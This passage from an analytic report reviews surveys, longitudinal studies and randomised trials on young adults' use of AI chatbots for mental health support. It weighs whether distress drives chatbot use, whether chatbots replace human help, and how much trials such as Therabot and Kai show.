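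The remaining explanations for the gap are growth in use and differences in method. Because the dates of the Rutgers-Harvard survey aren't available, the estimates here assume it took place around the start of May 2026, 14 months after RAND's first survey. If use among young adults kept rising as slowly as it did between the two RAND surveys, growth would explain about 3 points of the gap, and differences in method and chance would explain the other 9. If use rose at the same proportional rate as KFF's figure for health questions, growth would explain about 8 points, leaving 4 for method and chance.

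KFF's 28% for young adults in early 2026 weakly supports the higher growth estimate, since the margin of error for an age group that small is probably 8 points or more. Growth could reasonably explain about half the gap, but a quarter or two thirds would also fit the data. An earlier survey date would leave less time for growth.

The past-month figure is harder to reconcile with RAND's results. In the Rutgers-Harvard survey, 27% had used a chatbot for support within the past month, which is more than the 24.1% of RAND's 18-to-21-year-olds who had ever done so by November 2025. If the users in that RAND age group sought advice as often as RAND's younger users did, only about 10% of the age group did so at least monthly. Growth at KFF's rate would bring that to roughly 12% by May 2026. Regular use may have risen sharply in a few months, but it seems more likely that the two surveys measured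 different behaviour or reached different kinds of people.

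## Why chatbot users report more depression and anxiety

Young adults in the Rutgers-Harvard survey who had turned to chatbots in the past month had about twice the odds of reporting significant symptoms of depression or anxiety. Distress might lead people to chatbots, chatbots might make distress worse, something else might cause both, or some people might be more willing to admit to both. More than one of these explanations could be true.

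### What each explanation predicts

Chatbot users may report more depression and anxiety because distress leads people to chatbots. The survey asked about mental health support, and people who feel fine have little reason to seek it. Similarly, people who took a painkiller this month probably had more headaches than people who didn't. If this explanation is right, symptoms should get worse before chatbot use rises, and the link between use and symptoms should be strong for emotional conversations and weak for homework.

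Using chatbots might itself worsen depression and anxiety. Yusen Zhai, who led the University of Florida study, describes a loop in which a worried person asks a chatbot for reassurance, gets an answer, thinks of a new doubt and asks again. Zhai thinks this "could reinforce rumination, health anxiety or other distress". Unlike a search engine, which mostly returns links, a chatbot replies directly to every follow-up question, often with too much confidence. If chatbots harm people this way, heavy use should come before a rise in symptoms, and people who stop should tend to improve.

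A third factor, such as loneliness, could link chatbot use to symptoms even if neither affected the other. Suppose half of chatbot users and a quarter of non-users are lonely, and 70% of lonely people have significant symptoms, compared with 25% of everyone else. Then 47.5% of users and about 36% of non-users will have symptoms, which is an odds ratio of 1.6. Even a factor this strong would explain only part of the survey's odds ratio of 2.29 for depression, though several together could explain all of it. The link should shrink when researchers measure such a factor and adjust for it.

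The survey's other results don't fit well with two obvious explanations, loneliness and poor access to care. Past-month users were more likely to talk to friends and family, and the survey found no significant link between chatbot use and professional help. In Ueda's survey, people who had seen a mental health professional were more likely to use AI for support. These results don't rule out either explanation, since someone can talk to friends every day and still feel lonely, or see a therapist once a month and need more care than that.

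The way people answer questionnaires could also create a link. Suppose the true rates are 25% for chatbot use and 35% for symptoms, and the two are unrelated, but 5 of every 100 respondents answer yes to everything because they are careless or are bots. The survey would then show that 29% use chatbots and 38% have symptoms, with an odds ratio of 1.6 between the two.

Yes-saying should also link chatbot use to everything else on the questionnaire. If a quarter of the other respondents had sought professional help, 38% of apparent chatbot users would report it, compared with 25% of non-users. The Rutgers-Harvard survey was large enough to detect a gap like that but found none, so yes-saying on this scale is unlikely. Unusual candour about personal matters should produce a similar gap, because many people would rather not mention seeing a therapist.

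### Other surveys with the same link

In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Roy Perlis and colleagues asked 20,847 people in April and May 2025 how often they used AI for any purpose. They compared scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression scale, adjusting for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in urban, suburban or rural areas. People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62). Daily users as a whole, including those who used it several times a day, had 1.29 times the odds of scoring 10 or more (1.15 to 1.46). The patterns were similar for anxiety and irritability.

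When purposes were analyzed separately, personal use was associated with a score 0.31 points higher (0.10 to 0.52), while work and school use had no significant association. This makes it less likely that AI use in general is bad for mood. But "personal use" includes questions about recipes as well as breakups, and 87% of daily users reported it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) objected that the survey didn't show whether people wanted emotional advice, facts or help with their writing.

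Perlis and colleagues found no significant link among 18-to-24-year-olds, the age group in the Rutgers-Harvard survey. Only 214 of the 1,855 people in that group used AI daily. With so few daily users, the odds ratio would have to reach roughly 1.4 to be significant, so the result is compatible with the odds ratio of 1.29 for all ages. But the study would very likely have detected an odds ratio of 2.29. The two surveys probably differ because they asked about different things. A student who summarises lecture notes with ChatGPT every day would count as a daily user in the Perlis survey but as a non-user in the Rutgers-Harvard survey.

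The University of Florida study asked young adults whether they used AI for health questions of any kind. After adjustment, those who did had 46% greater odds of screening positive for depression and 52% greater odds for anxiety. The university's news release gives no confidence intervals, but they must be narrow with nearly 100,000 participants. If a tenth of them asked AI about their health, the interval for the anxiety odds ratio would be about 1.46 to 1.58. A large sample doesn't rule out a third factor, such as physical illness, which could make people both ask about their health and feel low. The release doesn't mention illness among the characteristics the researchers adjusted for.

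Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Highly Distressed Students Use AI for Mental Health* describes research that more closely matches the Rutgers-Harvard question. It covers 675 students at two US institutions who answered the 2024–2025 Healthy Minds Study, an annual web survey of college students. Of these, 18% had used AI for their mental health. Students with moderate depression, severe depression, severe anxiety or suicidality were each about twice as likely to have done so.

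Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues found a similar difference in Israel. Of the 584 adults aged 18 to 70 in their online panel sample, 171 (29.3%) had used AI for mental health support, according to AI PSYCH Portal's *Cross-Cultural Comparison Dashboard*. Among those in severe distress, the figure was 47%, as בליזובסקי (2026) reports in *בסקר ישראלי, 47% ממשתמשי הבינה המלאכותית שדיווחו על מצוקה קשה פנו אליה*, an article on an Israeli science site. The team measured distress with the DASS-21, a scale of depression, anxiety and stress with a maximum total of 126. The portal classes totals of 60 or more as "severe."

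Neither account gives the number of severely distressed people. If there were 50, the 47% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the implied unadjusted odds ratio between severe distress and AI support would be about 2.3. With 100, the odds ratio would be about 2.6. The 47% is the share of severely distressed people who had turned to AI. If there were 50 such people, only about 14% of the 171 people who had turned to AI would be severely distressed.

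The American results line up in a suggestive order:

| Use of AI | Source | Odds ratio, depression | Odds ratio, anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any purpose, daily | *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* | 1.29 (1.15–1.46) | Not given |
| Health questions | University of Florida | 1.46 | 1.52 |
| Mental health | Mass General Brigham | About twice as likely | About twice as likely (severe anxiety) |
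| Mental health support, past month | Rutgers-Harvard survey | 2.29 (roughly 1.8–2.9, estimated) | 1.88 (roughly 1.5–2.4, estimated) |

The link between chatbot use and depression and anxiety is stronger when the survey question is more directly about wanting help with feelings. We should expect this pattern if distress leads people to chatbots. Harm from chatbots could also produce it if emotional conversations were the harmful kind, but general screen time couldn't easily do so. The pattern is only weak evidence because the surveys also differ in age range, date and adjustments.

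*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, fits the pattern less neatly. Overall use of generative AI had no link with depressive symptoms after adjustment (a standardised coefficient of −0.016, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Students who used it for chat or companionship had slightly more symptoms (0.039), but so did those who used it for writing assistance (0.060) or programming (0.057), while those who used it to search for information had fewer (−0.089). Students who need help with essays and code are probably under more pressure, which would be a third factor behind both their AI use and their symptoms.

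Personality could also help explain why chatbot users report more depression and anxiety. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic chatbot use all helped to explain it. Neurotic people score higher on depression scales almost by definition, and they may well seek reassurance more often. The larger surveys of AI use don't appear to have measured this trait.

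### Why adjustment and heavier use don't settle the direction

An odds ratio is the same in both directions. Take 100 chatbot users, of whom 60 have symptoms, and 200 non-users, of whom 80 do:

odds of symptoms, users against non-users = (60 / 40) / (80 / 120) = 2.25

odds of chatbot use, people with symptoms against people without = (60 / 80) / (40 / 120) = 2.25

A researcher can therefore present the same answers as "chatbot users are more anxious" or "anxious people use chatbots more". Zhai's team treated AI use as the predictor and symptoms as the outcome. *Use of AI for Health Purposes and Its Association with Anxiety* uses Healthy Minds data from the same period, 2023–2024, but treats AI use as the outcome. It reports that students with higher anxiety scores were more likely to use AI for health purposes. The choice of outcome variable doesn't show whether either one caused the other.

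Adjusting for age, sex and income doesn't establish whether depression or chatbot use came first. A chatbot user who has more symptoms than a non-user of the same age, sex and income could have become depressed before or after she started confiding in ChatGPT.

Adjusting for the wrong factor can even hide a real effect. If loneliness leads students to use chatbots and also makes them depressed, a study that ignores loneliness will make chatbots look harmful when they aren't. But if chatbots make students lonely and the loneliness then makes them depressed, adjusting for loneliness will remove the harm the study was looking for. Researchers with only one questionnaire per student have to guess which is true. The model by Liu and colleagues has this problem because "problematic use" may be one way heavy use causes harm.

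Perlis and colleagues added social media use to their model to check whether time spent online explained the link between AI use and depression. The link didn't change, which counts against heavy screen use as the explanation. However, only 20% of their participants reported using social media at least daily, which seems very low for American adults. If many people underreported their use, the model would have only partly adjusted for it.

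Symptoms could rise with chatbot use even if every conversation helped a little, because depression could easily make people talk to a chatbot more. Someone who feels slightly low might have one conversation, and someone who can't sleep might have one every night. This is a problem for another common argument, that chatbots must be responsible if heavier users have more symptoms. A similar dose-response pattern helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, but it did so partly because early lung cancer doesn't make people take up smoking.

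It isn't very clear that symptoms rise with heavier use. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, people who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than people who never used it (0.35 to 1.37), while daily users scored 1.08 points higher. The intervals overlap too much for the difference between the two groups to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the heaviest users were worse off than daily users. It also isn't obvious which measure of use matters. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), an experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT, the effect on loneliness depended on how long they had had an account but not on how much time they usually spent with AI each day.

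### Studies that questioned the same people more than once

*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three survey waves from June 2024 to January 2025 to compare adults who used AI at least several times a week with adults who used it less or not at all. In an emulated trial, researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then select and weight people from existing data so that the groups resemble those the trial would have created.

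At follow-up, the frequent users' PHQ-9 scores were 0.18 points lower than the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher, so the study found no sign that frequent use made people more depressed. The top of that interval is well below the 1.08-point gap between daily users and people who never used AI in the team's other survey. The two studies defined frequent use differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gap came from something other than AI making people depressed over a few months. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the researchers' view that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding", meaning that other factors affected both AI use and depression.

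There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. Of the 19,099 people who answered the first survey, only 3,109 (16.3%) answered again. If frequent users who became depressed were especially likely to drop out, the study would miss the harm. Many frequent users had presumably also been using AI for months before the first survey, so their starting scores would already include any harm from that period.

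The study also counted every kind of AI use. Suppose one in ten frequent users confided in a chatbot and their scores rose by 3 points as a result, while the other users' scores didn't change. The average rise would be 0.3 points, well inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups that responded differently and found no significant evidence of any, but they could only compare people on traits that the survey recorded. They acknowledge that they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

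Two other studies looked at social uses of chatbots more directly. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who scored lower on a broad measure of social connection went on to use chatbots socially more often, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, Folk and Dunn found evidence that increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness.

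Folk and Dunn suggest a vicious circle, which would explain both results. I put more weight on the broad measure, which they describe as more stable.

The analyses were exploratory, and testing several measures makes it more likely that one will show a link by chance. Loneliness is also not the same as depression, although the two often go together.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them (37.1%) again an average of 12 months later. They measured general well-being, not symptoms. After they accounted for starting well-being and current use, intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later (standardised coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51). The results for companionship and sharing personal information were similar.

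Intensive use did have small indirect links to lower well-being. Intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who used chatbots intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The size of an indirect link is the product of its steps. More intensive use went with less in-person time (−0.17), and more in-person time went with higher well-being (about 0.14), so the link through in-person time is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02. Through this link, a person one standard deviation above average in intensity would be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being.

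The more serious problem is that chatbot use at follow-up, in-person time and final well-being were all measured in the same second questionnaire, so this part of the analysis is effectively cross-sectional. Someone who became unhappy during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then spent more time on Character.AI. The study's subtitle describes sustained companionship as "predicting" lower well-being, which makes the order of events sound clearer than it is.

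In the study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is consistent with the results for Folk and Dunn's broader measure. Together, the longitudinal results are better evidence that distress leads people to chatbots than that chatbots cause distress. They don't rule out a modest harmful effect, or a larger one in a small group.

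None of these studies focused on 18-to-24-year-olds or singled out the use of chatbots for mental health support, so there is almost no evidence on whether chatbot use or symptoms came first in the population the Rutgers-Harvard survey covered. Questioning its respondents again would be an obvious start. But if only 37% responded, as in the Character.AI study, about 150 of the 405 past-month users would remain. That would be enough to detect a large change in their symptoms relative to non-users, but probably not a difference of half a point on the PHQ-9.

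## Whether chatbots replace help from people

Allem has asked whether chatbots help young adults through difficulties or replace the support they would otherwise get from people. Ueda notes that some clinicians warn that AI could eventually replace human counsellors.

A chatbot replaces human help if someone uses it when they would otherwise have called a friend or booked a therapist. It adds to human help if they also turn to people, or if they would otherwise have told nobody. A survey can't measure what people would have done without the chatbot, so most of the evidence is indirect.

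### Two readings of the survey's result

Respondents to the Rutgers-Harvard survey who had used chatbots in the past month were more likely than other respondents to talk to friends and family. This suggests that people use chatbots in addition to talking to others. If chatbots were replacing conversations with friends on a large scale, we would expect users to talk to friends less than non-users do.

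The result for professional help looks more worrying. Past-month users reported more symptoms, but the researchers found no significant link between chatbot use and professional help, so many users may need care they aren't getting. These users could still be getting support from people they know. For example, a student on a waiting list for therapy might talk to both her roommate and ChatGPT.

The result for friends is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who talk readily about their problems may be more likely both to use chatbots and to talk to friends. Suppose half of young adults are open and half are reserved. Without chatbots, 80% of the open half and 30% of the reserved half would talk to friends. Now suppose 40% of the open half and 14% of the reserved half use chatbots, and one in ten of the users who would have talked to friends uses a chatbot instead. About 60% of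 users would talk to friends, compared with about 51% of non-users. The odds ratio would be 1.5, roughly what the survey found, even though chatbots were replacing friends for some people.

A yes-or-no question would also miss partial replacement. Someone who used to call a friend every evening and now calls once a week would still answer that they had talked to a friend.

### Why adjusting for symptoms matters

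A hypothetical example shows how much adjusting for symptoms could change the meaning of the professional help result. Suppose 60% of past-month users and 35% of non-users have significant symptoms. Suppose also that 40% of people with symptoms see a professional, as do 10% of people without them, whether or not they use chatbots. The shares in care would then be:

users: 60% × 40% + 40% × 10% = 28%

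non-users: 35% × 40% + 65% × 10% = 20.5%

Users should therefore be in care more often than non-users, with an odds ratio of about 1.5, simply because more of them have symptoms. If an unadjusted comparison found 20.5% of both groups in care, the rate among users would be 7.5 percentage points lower than expected. If that whole shortfall were among users with symptoms, only 27.5% of them would be in care, compared with 40% of non-users with symptoms. That would mean about 30 of the roughly 405 past-month users were going without care they would otherwise get.

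If the model already adjusted for symptoms, an odds ratio of 1 would mean no shortfall.

It's unclear from the public accounts of the survey whether the model behind this result adjusted for symptoms. I suspect it didn't. The researchers treated symptoms and help-seeking as separate outcomes, and they couldn't have adjusted for depression when depression was the outcome. If they adjusted for the same characteristics in every analysis, those characteristics didn't include symptoms.

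If that guess is right, the lack of a significant link is moderately good evidence of a shortfall. With the hypothetical rates above, a survey of this size would detect the expected 7.5-point gap about 84% of the time, or about two thirds of the time if weighting reduced its precision to that of 1,000 people. But finding a shortfall wouldn't show that chatbots caused it. People who can't afford a therapist, or don't want one, may turn to ChatGPT because they have no professional help.

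### Chatbot users and professional care in other studies

In RAND's follow-up survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of respondents who had talked to a physician about their mental health in the past six months had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Based on the published percentages, the figure for everyone else was about 17%. After adjustment for age, sex, race and ethnicity, region and metropolitan residence, the odds of chatbot use were 1.89 times as high among those who had talked to a physician (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03).

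That is evidence against the idea that chatbots generally keep young people away from doctors. It doesn't show that chatbots encourage them to go, because the researchers didn't measure symptoms. In the hypothetical example, symptoms alone produced an odds ratio of 1.5, which is well inside RAND's interval.

The same data are also consistent with a lot of unmet need. About 30% of chatbot users had talked to a physician, compared with about 19% of non-users, so about 70% of users hadn't. Many of them may not have needed to. Others may have seen a therapist or school counsellor, but it's unclear whether that counted, because McBain and colleagues describe the question as being about a "clinician" in one place and a "physician" in others.

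RAND's result may not conflict with the Rutgers-Harvard one. If the Rutgers-Harvard survey had found an odds ratio of 1.3, it might not have been statistically significant, and its confidence interval would have reached about 1.7. The surveys also covered different ages and asked about different kinds of help.

In the survey of English schools, 92.1% of the 662 students who had used AI for mental health support had also sought help elsewhere, which implies that only about 50 relied on AI alone. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other support rather than replacing it.

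The 92.1% figure is probably too high for teenagers in general, because a questionnaire about mental health support was most likely to pick up students who saw themselves as looking for help. If the informational websites on the questionnaire's list counted as help elsewhere, the 92.1% could also include students who had not spoken to a person.

Among the English users, 55.9% found AI helpful and 63.2% wanted more support. If the same students answered both questions, at least 19% found it helpful and still wanted more. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that AI may be meeting some of the need for support but not all of it. That seems reasonable, but the result would be easier to interpret alongside the equivalent figure for students who had seen a counsellor, many of whom presumably wanted more support too.

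Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, studied adults making a first visit to a psychotherapy outpatient clinic at a German university hospital. Of the 812 patients who answered the question, 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The share hardly varied with their history of treatment:

| Psychotherapy | Patients in the comparison | Had used a chatbot for mental health |
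|---|---|---|
| Never | 172 | 27.3% |
| In the past | 227 | 29.5% |
| Currently | 155 | 31.6% |

Diel and colleagues infer that patients use chatbots both as a substitute for therapy and alongside it. Use alongside therapy is clear enough, since almost a third of the patients currently in therapy had used a chatbot, although some may have done so before the therapy began. Substitution is more doubtful. Patients who have never had therapy but have come to a psychotherapy clinic are trying to get it, so chatbots evidently haven't replaced it for good. The study would have missed people who found a chatbot sufficient, since they wouldn't have been in the waiting room.

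The comparison is also imprecise. The difference between patients currently in therapy and those who had never had it was 4.3 points, with a 95% interval of about −6 to 14.

A hundred of the German patients described their experiences in writing, and their answers include examples of both uses. Seven used a chatbot to make up for a lack of social contact, and one of them found it helpful "when I don't have anyone to talk to at the moment". Seven said it had pointed them to support services, and one had used it to prepare for a medical appointment.

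### Friends, family and suicidal thoughts

Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. The participants were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to informal sources such as friends and family, or to formal ones such as therapists and doctors.

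People who were more willing to use a chatbot were no more or less willing to use informal or formal sources as a whole, but they were more willing to use anonymous online sources. With a sample of 58, however, the study could easily have missed a modest link. The correlation measure Heo and colleagues used runs from −1 to 1, and a link would need to reach about 0.18 to be significant.

The researchers then adjusted for each person's general willingness to seek help, so that differences between open and reserved people would not obscure whether someone leans towards chatbots or friends. After this adjustment, people who were more willing to use a chatbot were less willing to turn to friends, but more willing to turn to a partner. The Rutgers-Harvard researchers may have found a positive link with friends partly because they did not make this adjustment.

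But this is weak evidence that chatbots replace help from people. Heo and colleagues examined several sources of help in a small sample, so one or two links could have arisen by chance. They also measured intentions rather than whether people sought help. Adjusting for overall willingness can itself make the links between sources more negative, because among people with the same total, anyone who scores higher on one source has to score lower on others.

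Experiments are better suited to this question. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in which people gave up ChatGPT, provides evidence that using it displaces some time with other people. However, participants gave up its help with essays and recipes as well as its emotional support, so the result doesn't show that conversations about feelings caused the displacement.

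### Telling people about the chatbot

In RAND's follow-up, 63.3% of the young people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Another 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or physician; some had told both.

This is compatible with the Rutgers-Harvard finding that chatbot users talk more to friends and family. The Rutgers-Harvard researchers asked whether people had turned to others for support, while RAND asked whether they had told anyone about using a chatbot. A student might tell her sister about her panic attacks without mentioning that she got her breathing exercise from ChatGPT. The 63.3% therefore doesn't show that most users keep their problems to themselves.

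It's hard to know whether 63.3% is high because McBain and colleagues know of no directly comparable study of how often young people tell their parents about mental health care from a human. More than half of the users in the RAND survey sought this kind of advice less than once a month. Some of them may have told nobody because they had little to report, such as a single question about exam nerves.

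A more practical concern is that some users don't tell their doctors about the chatbot. About 30% of the users had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, but at most 16.4% had told any trusted adult about the chatbot. So at least 14% of users, or nearly half of those who had talked to a physician, hadn't told the physician about it. Some of them may have started using a chatbot only after the appointment. McBain and colleagues worry that clinicians who don't know about the chatbot can't correct its bad advice.

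Users who had talked to a physician were about as likely as other users to have told someone about the chatbot (odds ratio 1.01). With only 54 such users, the interval is wide (0.43 to 2.35), so a large difference in either direction is possible.

### Why young people choose a chatbot

Some of the reasons that respondents gave in the Rutgers-Harvard survey suggest that chatbots add to help from people, while others suggest that they replace it. The most common reason, availability at any time, suggests an addition, because someone who uses ChatGPT at three in the morning would often otherwise be lying awake rather than talking to a person. About half of users mentioned feeling less judged than by people, which fits replacement better because it implies that they had considered telling a person.

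According to 24 Канал's figures, about 12% of all respondents chose a chatbot partly because it costs less than therapy. These respondents come closest to describing a replacement for professional care, but someone who can't afford therapy might not have gone anyway. Asking users what they would have done without a chatbot would help, although people aren't always good at predicting this.

Interviews can explore motives in more depth than a list of survey answers. *AI Chatbots as Emerging Tools in Youth Mental Health Help-Seeking* draws on interviews with nine people aged 19 to 22 in New Jersey. They described chatbots as a private, judgement-free first step and a way to fill gaps in their knowledge. They also said it was hard to recognise that they had a problem, and a chatbot might help with that before they consider therapy.

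The interviewees preferred human connection and recognised that chatbots couldn't replace it. Nine interviews are too few to show how many young people who start with a chatbot go on to seek help from people. Someone who prefers talking to people may still not do so, particularly if they turned to a chatbot out of embarrassment.

RAND's researchers attributed the chatbot use they found in their first survey to low cost, immediacy and perceived privacy, according to Psychiatric News' *More than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots*. The researchers inferred these reasons, which resemble those that users gave in the Rutgers-Harvard survey.

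Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* reports that, after the follow-up, the researchers suspected many young people were using chatbots to fill in for professionals who were scarce or out of reach. They thought some might use both, and others might turn to a chatbot because they already used it for other things. In Powell's (2026) *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, a survey researcher similarly says chatbots could help make up for the shortage of clinicians, provided the advice is sound.

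The evidence that young adults use chatbots because professional help is in short supply is mixed. Among chatbot users in the RAND follow-up, the odds of seeking advice at least monthly were 5.45 times as high for Black respondents as for white respondents. McBain and colleagues suggest this may reflect poorer access to professionals or less responsive care. But only 16 of the users were Black, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 20.66.

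If young adults used chatbots mainly because professionals are in short supply, we would also expect more use outside metropolitan areas, where American therapists tend to be scarcer. The survey found no significant difference, with an odds ratio of 1.09 for metropolitan respondents. The interval ran from 0.57 to 2.08, so use could still be somewhat higher in rural areas.

### Whether warnings encourage people to seek professional help

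How a chatbot presents itself might affect whether people treat it as a first step toward help from people or as a replacement for it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested this with 768 college students. Each student read a description of a university chatbot that offered general information, coping suggestions, reassurance and guidance on finding help.

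The researchers randomly assigned 192 students to each of four versions. One had no extra message, one had a promise to protect personal data, one had a warning that the chatbot was no substitute for professional care, and one had both the promise and the warning. The students then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements.

| Message | Would seek professional help | Would use the chatbot as a supplement | Risk of relying on it too much |
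|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 3.28 | 3.10 |
| Privacy promise | 3.39 | 3.66 | 3.03 |
| Warning | 3.77 | 3.48 | 2.66 |
| Both | 3.96 | 4.00 | 2.42 |

The warning alone raised students' intention to seek professional help by 0.43 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a few lines of text. It also made them more willing to use the chatbot as a supplement, so in this experiment there was no trade-off between using the chatbot and intending to see a professional.

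The questions probably account for part of the effect. The warning told students to contact qualified professionals if their distress became severe, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would. Many students may have repeated what they had just read. Nobody in the experiment talked to a chatbot, and a warning on the first screen may have little influence on someone who has been confiding in one for months.

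Every student read about a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether having one makes people less likely to seek professional help. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest testing the messages in working chatbots and recording whether users click through to sources of help or take up referrals. Adding a group without a chatbot to such a trial would test directly whether chatbots replace help from people.

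## Whether chatbots help or harm people in distress

The Rutgers-Harvard survey didn't measure whether chatbots made users feel better or worse, or whether their advice was good. Randomised trials give the best evidence on average effects, but most are too small and too short to detect rare, severe harms. To study those, researchers have to rely on company records, tests of chatbots' answers and reports of individual cases, all of which have serious gaps.

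### Trials of purpose-built chatbots

The best-known trial tested Dartmouth's Therabot on 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 points on the waiting list; after eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*).

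Over four weeks, people on the waiting list improved about 43% as much as people who used Therabot. People tend to join trials when they feel particularly bad, and many then recover somewhat without treatment. The 3.5-point gap between the groups is therefore a better estimate of Therabot's effect than the Therabot group's total improvement. Even that estimate may be too high, because people given Therabot probably hoped it would work, while people on the waiting list knew they weren't getting it.

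The largest of these trials also had the participants closest in age to those in the Rutgers-Harvard survey. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students, average age 23, to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety scores on the GAD-7 had fallen 2.15 points more with Kai than on the waiting list (95% interval 1.65 to 2.65), and depression scores on the PHQ-9 1.99 points more (1.35 to 2.63). Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups.

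The advantage for anxiety was still there three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. But about 35% of each group had dropped out by then.

Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points, but it beat the waiting list by nearly the same margin, 2.15 points. Group therapy therefore did no better than the waiting list, so the trial doesn't show that Kai can outperform a therapist whose treatment works.

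ConsultantLive reported that among students who started with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9% of the Kai group fell below the clinical cutoff, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. These percentages look much more impressive than an average difference of 2 points, partly because a student who moves from just above the cutoff to just below it counts as a complete success.

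*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports another trial in students, in the United States. It tested Flourish, a wellbeing app with a generative chatbot, on 486 undergraduates at three institutions. After six weeks, students with the app reported better mood and less loneliness than students on a waiting list. The app is meant to prevent distress, so the result is little evidence of how it would affect students who are already depressed.

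A trial published around the start of December 2026 found that a maternal health chatbot, Rosie, had no clear effect on depression or anxiety. The 400 participants, who were pregnant people and new parents, mostly from ethnic minorities, got either Rosie or a monthly children's book club. A year later, depression scores (PHQ-9) were 0.23 points lower in the Rosie group, with an interval from 1.05 lower to 0.59 higher, and anxiety scores (GAD-7) were 0.10 points higher (0.77 lower to 0.96 higher). However, most participants had few symptoms at the start, with median scores of 3 for depression and 2 for anxiety, so they had little room for improvement.

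Gallagher reports that, within the chatbot group, people who used Rosie more had anxiety scores 1.63 points higher than people who used it less. The randomised comparison found no such effect, so the link between heavier use and anxiety would have been misleading on its own.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, tend to find a modest benefit for depression and mixed results for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an average reduction in depression of 0.40 standard deviations (0.17 to 0.62), or roughly 2 points on the PHQ-9, across ten studies. For anxiety, the average reduction across eight studies was 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

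*Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials with 2,220 participants and found a similar average reduction of 0.46, but the interval around that average ran from a reduction of 1.02 to an increase of 0.10. The plausible range for the true effect in a new setting was wider, from a reduction of 1.50 to an increase of 0.58, so the effect there could be anything from a very large benefit to considerable harm.

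Pooling the results of weak trials doesn't correct the trials' flaws. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, describes a meta-analysis of 32 trials in which 13 had a high risk of bias and only 8 had a low risk. Five of the 32 lasted a day or less. It's also unclear how long benefits last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months.

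### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) note in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* that most earlier trials tested chatbots that follow rules or pick from prewritten replies. Their trial is unusual because one group used ordinary ChatGPT. They assigned 147 English-speaking adults to ChatGPT, a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, or no chatbot. The researchers instructed the 60 people in the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week, for at least ten minutes, about whatever was bothering them.

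After three weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen 2.47 points more in the ChatGPT group than in the group without a chatbot. Kuta and colleagues describe this difference, 0.44 standard deviations, as comparable to typical results for psychotherapy. ChatMind did about as well as ChatGPT.

| Chatbot | Participants in the trial | Comparison group | Length | Extra fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
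| Therabot | 210 adults with significant symptoms | Waiting list | 4 weeks | 3.50 |
| Kai | 995 distressed students | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 1.99 (1.35 to 2.63) |
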